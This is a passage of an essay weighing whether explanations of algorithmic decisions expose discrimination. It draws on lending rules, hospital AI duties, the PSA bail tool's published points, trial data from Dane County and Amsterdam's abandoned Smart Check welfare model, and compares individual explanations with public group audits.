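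This combination is better suited to finding discrimination than the rules for lenders are. The defendant can find errors in his own case, and researchers can use the underlying data to compare error rates between racial groups if the records include race. The law covers only pretrial tools, though, so it would not have helped a defendant who, like Loomis, was challenging his sentence.

### Decision tools in medicine

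American hospitals must look for possible discrimination in their tools, but they do not have to explain a score to the patient. The duty comes from a 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Hospitals, clinics and insurers covered by the rule must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient-care tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. They had to comply with both duties by 1 May 2025.

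In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider rule's coverage of gender identity but left the duties concerning race and age in place.

Searching by inputs is manageable because a hospital can ask a vendor for a list of features without needing an explanation method. But inputs are a poor guide to where the harm is. The cost-predicting algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to flag it in the search, but the inputs would not have suggested a racial problem.

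Conversely, a tool that uses sex to interpret a blood test correctly would be on the list, although removing sex could make it less accurate for women. The rule separately bans discrimination through any patient-care tool, whatever its inputs. To find a fault like the one in the cost algorithm, a hospital would have to compare patients with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

### One person's reasons and a group's results

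The hypothetical lender described earlier refused 31 of 100 applicants in group A and 45 of 100 in group B. Suppose it sent all 76 a complete and accurate letter explaining the refusal. Each person could check the facts and perhaps correct an error, but none could see the 14-point gap between the groups, because only a count of approvals by group would reveal it.

The letters would be much more useful to an auditor who could sort them by group. If career gaps were the main reason in 20 of group B's 45 letters and 3 of group A's 31, the auditor would know which feature to investigate first. The lender would need to have used the same reference for every applicant, since otherwise the difference might come from the references instead of the applicants.

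To do this, the auditor needs to know who belongs to which group. Most American mortgage lenders have to report applicants' race and sex, along with the outcome and any reasons for refusal. For most other consumer loans, the regulation generally forbids lenders from asking about race, so the auditor would have to rely on estimates.

Small-business lenders were due to keep records more like those for mortgages. But according to the CFPB's summary, a rule of 1 May 2026 dropped prices, reasons for refusal, and the more detailed racial and ethnic categories from the data they must collect. An auditor could use the remaining data to compare refusals between broad racial groups, but not the reasons lenders gave for them.

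## Whether transparency makes decision-makers accountable

Congress hoped in 1976 that lenders who had to give reasons would discriminate less. Supporters of transparency likewise argue that once courts, hospitals and public agencies explain their decisions, somebody will notice any discrimination and make it stop.

1. The explanation is true of the system.
2. The person who receives it can recognise discrimination from it.
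3. That person has the power to act.
4. The action changes the system.

One successful challenge might be enough to change the invented lender's model, so all four premises may need to hold together for only one of the 45 people it refused in group B. If each premise had an independent 50% chance of holding for each person, about 1 in 16 people would succeed, and the chance of at least one success would be about 95%. In practice, though, a premise tends to fail for everyone at once. For example, if none of the letters can reveal a proxy, all 45 recipients will miss it.

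### The case for explaining decisions

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people need explanations for what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to put their interests to a decision-maker and plan around the rules. A loan applicant who doesn't know the lender's rule can't point out a mistake or prepare for her next application. Vredenburgh argues that institutions with power over people who can't easily opt out owe them an account of the rules behind a decision and of what justifies those rules, and that the burden of providing it is tolerable.

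*No right to an explanation*, by contrast, argues that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. This dispute has limited bearing on finding discrimination. An institution can owe someone an explanation that reveals nothing about discrimination, and a regulator can demand useful records that no individual has a right to see.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. It proposes telling a refused loan applicant which small change in her data, such as a higher income, would have reversed the decision. The lender can do this without revealing its model, and the applicant can check whether it has her income right. But Wachter and colleagues accept that such explanations do not provide the statistical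 evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, defends algorithms by comparing them with people. A manager who rejects a woman for a job can give a plausible reason and sincerely believe it, but nobody can rerun his decision with a male candidate. An investigator can rerun a model repeatedly and examine its training data and the outcome it predicts. Investigators can do this only if the law requires developers to keep those records and hand them over.

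*Man and machine* reviews a study of bail decisions whose researchers had to analyse past releases to discover that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. The judges often released high-risk defendants who faced minor charges, and treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. If the judges had used a published formula, anyone could have looked up how much the charge counted.

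### Making sure the explanation is true

A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe a model, and a company suspected of discrimination has a motive to choose an explanation that makes its model look fair. Deck and colleagues quote a warning by Aïvodji and colleagues that vague legal rules let dishonest companies hide unfair models behind misleading explanations. The person who receives the explanation usually cannot test it.

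In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) points out that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She proposes using interpretable models instead, such as a set of three rules that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone who reads them can see that they use sex and age, without having to choose a baseline or a way of filling in absent features.

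The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin replies that the difference is often negligible for records with meaningful features, such as age and number of convictions. *Man and machine* gives her some support, reporting mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. Lenders may lose more accuracy by using a readable model. In the Southern European loan data described earlier, a neural network was clearly more accurate than logistic regression.

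But logistic regression is not the only readable option. An explainable boosting machine is more flexible because it learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up their heights:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

Here b is a constant, each x is a feature's value, and each f is that feature's curve. Some versions also include terms for pairs of features. An auditor can print the curves and see exactly how much a person's income or number of past addresses contributed to the model's output. These contributions are part of the model itself, so they always describe it accurately.

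Sometimes an organisation has a good reason not to publish its model, for example because people could exploit the details to cheat. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) offer a way to check such a model in *Accountable Algorithms*:

1. Before deciding any cases, the organisation publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule. This works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the rule, and the organisation can't replace it later.
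2. For each decision, it publishes a commitment to the person's data and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the sealed rule gives this result for this data, but reveals nothing else.
3. The person, or a court, checks the proof by computer.

This procedure would catch a lender that secretly used a harsher rule for some applicants than the one it had committed to. If the committed rule were itself discriminatory, the procedure would not reveal this, because every applicant would receive a valid proof that the lender had followed the rule. The same technique can prove that a rule has an agreed property, such as not taking race as an input. But a rule that used postcode instead would pass that test, so somebody still has to choose the right property to test or examine the rule itself.

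### Following a rule without being able to judge it

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish rules that people can't understand from rules that they can understand but that make no intuitive sense to them. A true explanation helps with the first problem but often not with the second. A woman who learns that the invented lender takes off three points for each year of career gap understands the rule, but she still doesn't know whether career gaps predict default, whether the lender considered a fairer measure, or how other women fared.

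Selbst and Barocas want developers to document why they built a model as they did, including why they chose its data and target. For the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited, such a document would have recorded the decision to predict cost instead of illness.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for bail decisions is a good test because so little of it is secret. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* sets out its nine factors and explains how they turn into points. The factors cover the current charge and criminal history, plus age, and none of them is race or sex. They produce separate scores for missing court and for a new arrest, and a warning flag for a new violent arrest. The published points for a new arrest are:

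| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 2 |

Under the PSA, a 22-year-old with a pending charge and one misdemeanour conviction gets 6 points, which converts to 4 on a six-point scale. If he were 23, he would get 4 points, which converts to 3. Unlike a defendant with a COMPAS score, he can see exactly how much his age raised his score. In the report on his case, courts must also list his result for every factor, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022).

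A defendant can't tell from the table of points whether the tool is fair to people of his race. According to Stanford Law School (2019), the designers based the points on how strongly each factor was statistically linked to the outcome, and left out housing, employment and health. Any racial bias in the arrest records would affect those links, but the table would look just as reasonable. The points also don't determine how much risk justifies bail. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation that takes into account how much risk the local authorities will tolerate.

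The best reply is that researchers can use the published formula to find what a defendant would miss. *Man and machine* describes a review of 11 studies of pretrial tools. The studies generally found that the tools predicted about equally well for different racial groups, although three found weaker predictions for defendants of colour. The review relied mainly on predictive parity, which requires that people labelled high-risk reoffend at the same rate in each group. The dispute over COMPAS showed that a tool can do well on that standard and still wrongly label people in one group as high-risk more often than people in another.

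### What judges did with a transparent score

Someone who recognises discrimination may be unable to stop it. A defendant at a bail hearing, for example, can understand every point in his risk score, but the judge still decides whether to release him. Ananny and Crawford (2018) warn in *Seeing without Knowing* that transparency can be disconnected from power. If an organisation reveals a harmful practice and nobody can impose a consequence, the practice continues, and the people who learn about it may become more cynical.

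The randomised trial of the PSA mentioned earlier took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the person's record if the case number was even, and nothing if it was odd. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond (a written promise to return to court).

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 25% of cases after seeing it. The 70% agreement rate often quoted for this trial therefore matches the cases in which the judge had no printout. The printout also did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

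Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did, especially for non-white arrestees. In this case, the judge's freedom to ignore a transparent tool protected some arrestees from unnecessary bail.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, published the number of decisions for each group in the same trial. These counts, from 1,891 first hearings, give the following rates of cash bail:

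| Arrestees | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 25.0% |
| Non-white | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Men | 26.4% | 28.2% |

The racial gap shrank from 3.9 points to 1.3, but that change has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it could easily be chance. The gap between men and women grew from 5.5 points to 12.0, a change with a margin of error of about 9 points. Imai and colleagues used a more elaborate analysis and similarly found little effect on racial differences and suggestive evidence of a wider gender gap. Both papers used interim data from one county.

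There is also little evidence from elsewhere that publishing the formula reduced racial disparities. New Jersey adopted the PSA statewide in 2017 as part of a wider bail reform. Its jail population fell, but the state's courts reported that the population's racial and ethnic make-up stayed largely the same. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, an evaluation by the research organisation MDRC found no effect on racial disparities.

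The most favourable evidence concerns a different tool, used in federal courts. *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations* analysed more than 650,000 cases and found that racial disparities in recommendations to detain people fell by 75% between 2004 and 2024. The disparities fell significantly after the tool came into full use in 2011 and stayed lower. But other things also changed over those two decades, and the study measured recommendations, not judges' decisions.

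UMass Chan Medical School suggests that studies may find risk scores have no effect on disparities because judges don't receive the scores or don't use them. This is a fair defence of the tools, but it does little to support the argument that transparency makes decision-makers accountable. Publishing the PSA's formula did not oblige any judge to use the scores or to answer for ignoring them.

A recommendation might even make judges less accountable. Albright, who studied bail decisions in Kentucky, tested the theory that a judge suffers less for a visible mistake if she was following a recommendation, since she can point to it in her defence. If that is right, a respected public formula gives the public a standard to hold judges to but also gives judges an excuse.

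### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built a readable model, Smart Check, to identify which applications for welfare benefits needed investigation. The city also had people with the power to stop it. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine that used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of past addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcode.

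The city tested the model on past applications before using it on new ones. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of the original model for people with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
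| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures favour Dutch applicants and the last favours non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Applicants with a non-Western nationality did even worse, and were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality.

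These results came from counting the errors in each group. The model's curves could not have revealed them, because a curve for the number of past addresses does not show who has many addresses or how often suspicion based on that number is wrong.

The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality, and the gap on the city's chosen measure almost disappeared. But the gap in the last row grew, and so did a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

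In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

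Lighthouse Reports suggests the excess came from setting the cut-off too low, since more than half of the training cases needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The reversal is harder to explain, even with full access to a readable model, though part of it may be chance. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 18% of 800 men and 22% of 800 women, the four-point difference would have a margin of error of about four points.

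In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify and that other parties would have been right to criticise him, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). This is an example of accountability, because an official who expected to answer for the system saw evidence that it was biased and stopped it.

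Explanations to applicants played no part in it. The people with the most at stake had already objected through the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. They got the city to drop some features, including age, but when they called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, the city continued. They understood the plan well enough to oppose it but lacked the power to stop it, as Ananny and Crawford would have predicted.

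Journalists didn't directly force the decision either, since they published their findings in June 2025, long after the pilot had ended. But they had been asking the city for records since January 2023, so officials knew that outsiders would examine the results.

Amsterdam's public description of the model became outdated. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page was last edited in September 2025 and marks the tool as out of use, but it still includes the city's claim, made before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. Ananny and Crawford include timing among the limits of transparency, because a disclosure can be accurate when an organisation makes it and false later.

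### What a public audit adds to individual explanations

As with the invented lender's refusal letters, a perfect explanation could have helped a wrongly flagged applicant correct her file, but it would not have shown her that Smart Check made the same mistake more often with people like her.

| | Explanation to one person | Public audit of groups |
|---|---|---|
| What it can reveal | Wrong facts, or a rule applied incorrectly | Unequal approvals or errors, whatever feature causes them |
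| What it can miss | A disparity across many correct files | A mistake in one person's file |
| Who can use it | The person affected | Officials, courts, journalists and campaigners |
| What it requires | The person's data and a faithful account of the model | Group membership and reliable outcomes for many people |

A public audit also reveals choices that no applicant would see, such as Amsterdam's decision to count needless investigations and not to look at parents. People who disagree with those choices can argue for others. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* explains the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. An audit meets that requirement better than private letters do, because the public can learn from it without thousands of recipients having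 to compare their letters.

Privacy law makes such audits harder, but not impossible. European rules prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists its applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests for officials to run on the real data and received only totals for each group. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement was the first of its kind. It required some trust, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures. It was still a great improvement on Rotterdam, where Lighthouse Reports spent two years pursuing the data, model and code behind a similar system.

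Audits also tend to come late. Hilde Weerts, a co-author of the study on unlawful proxies, told Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can really only be established after it has happened. Testing a model on past applications, as Amsterdam did, can catch some of it before anyone is harmed. But Amsterdam's test missed the reversal that appeared in the pilot, so an organisation has to keep checking a model's results after it starts using it.

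In the audit, the city also measured its caseworkers' errors as a baseline for Smart Check, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein expected algorithms to encourage this kind of comparison. When Amsterdam dropped the model, it went back to those caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
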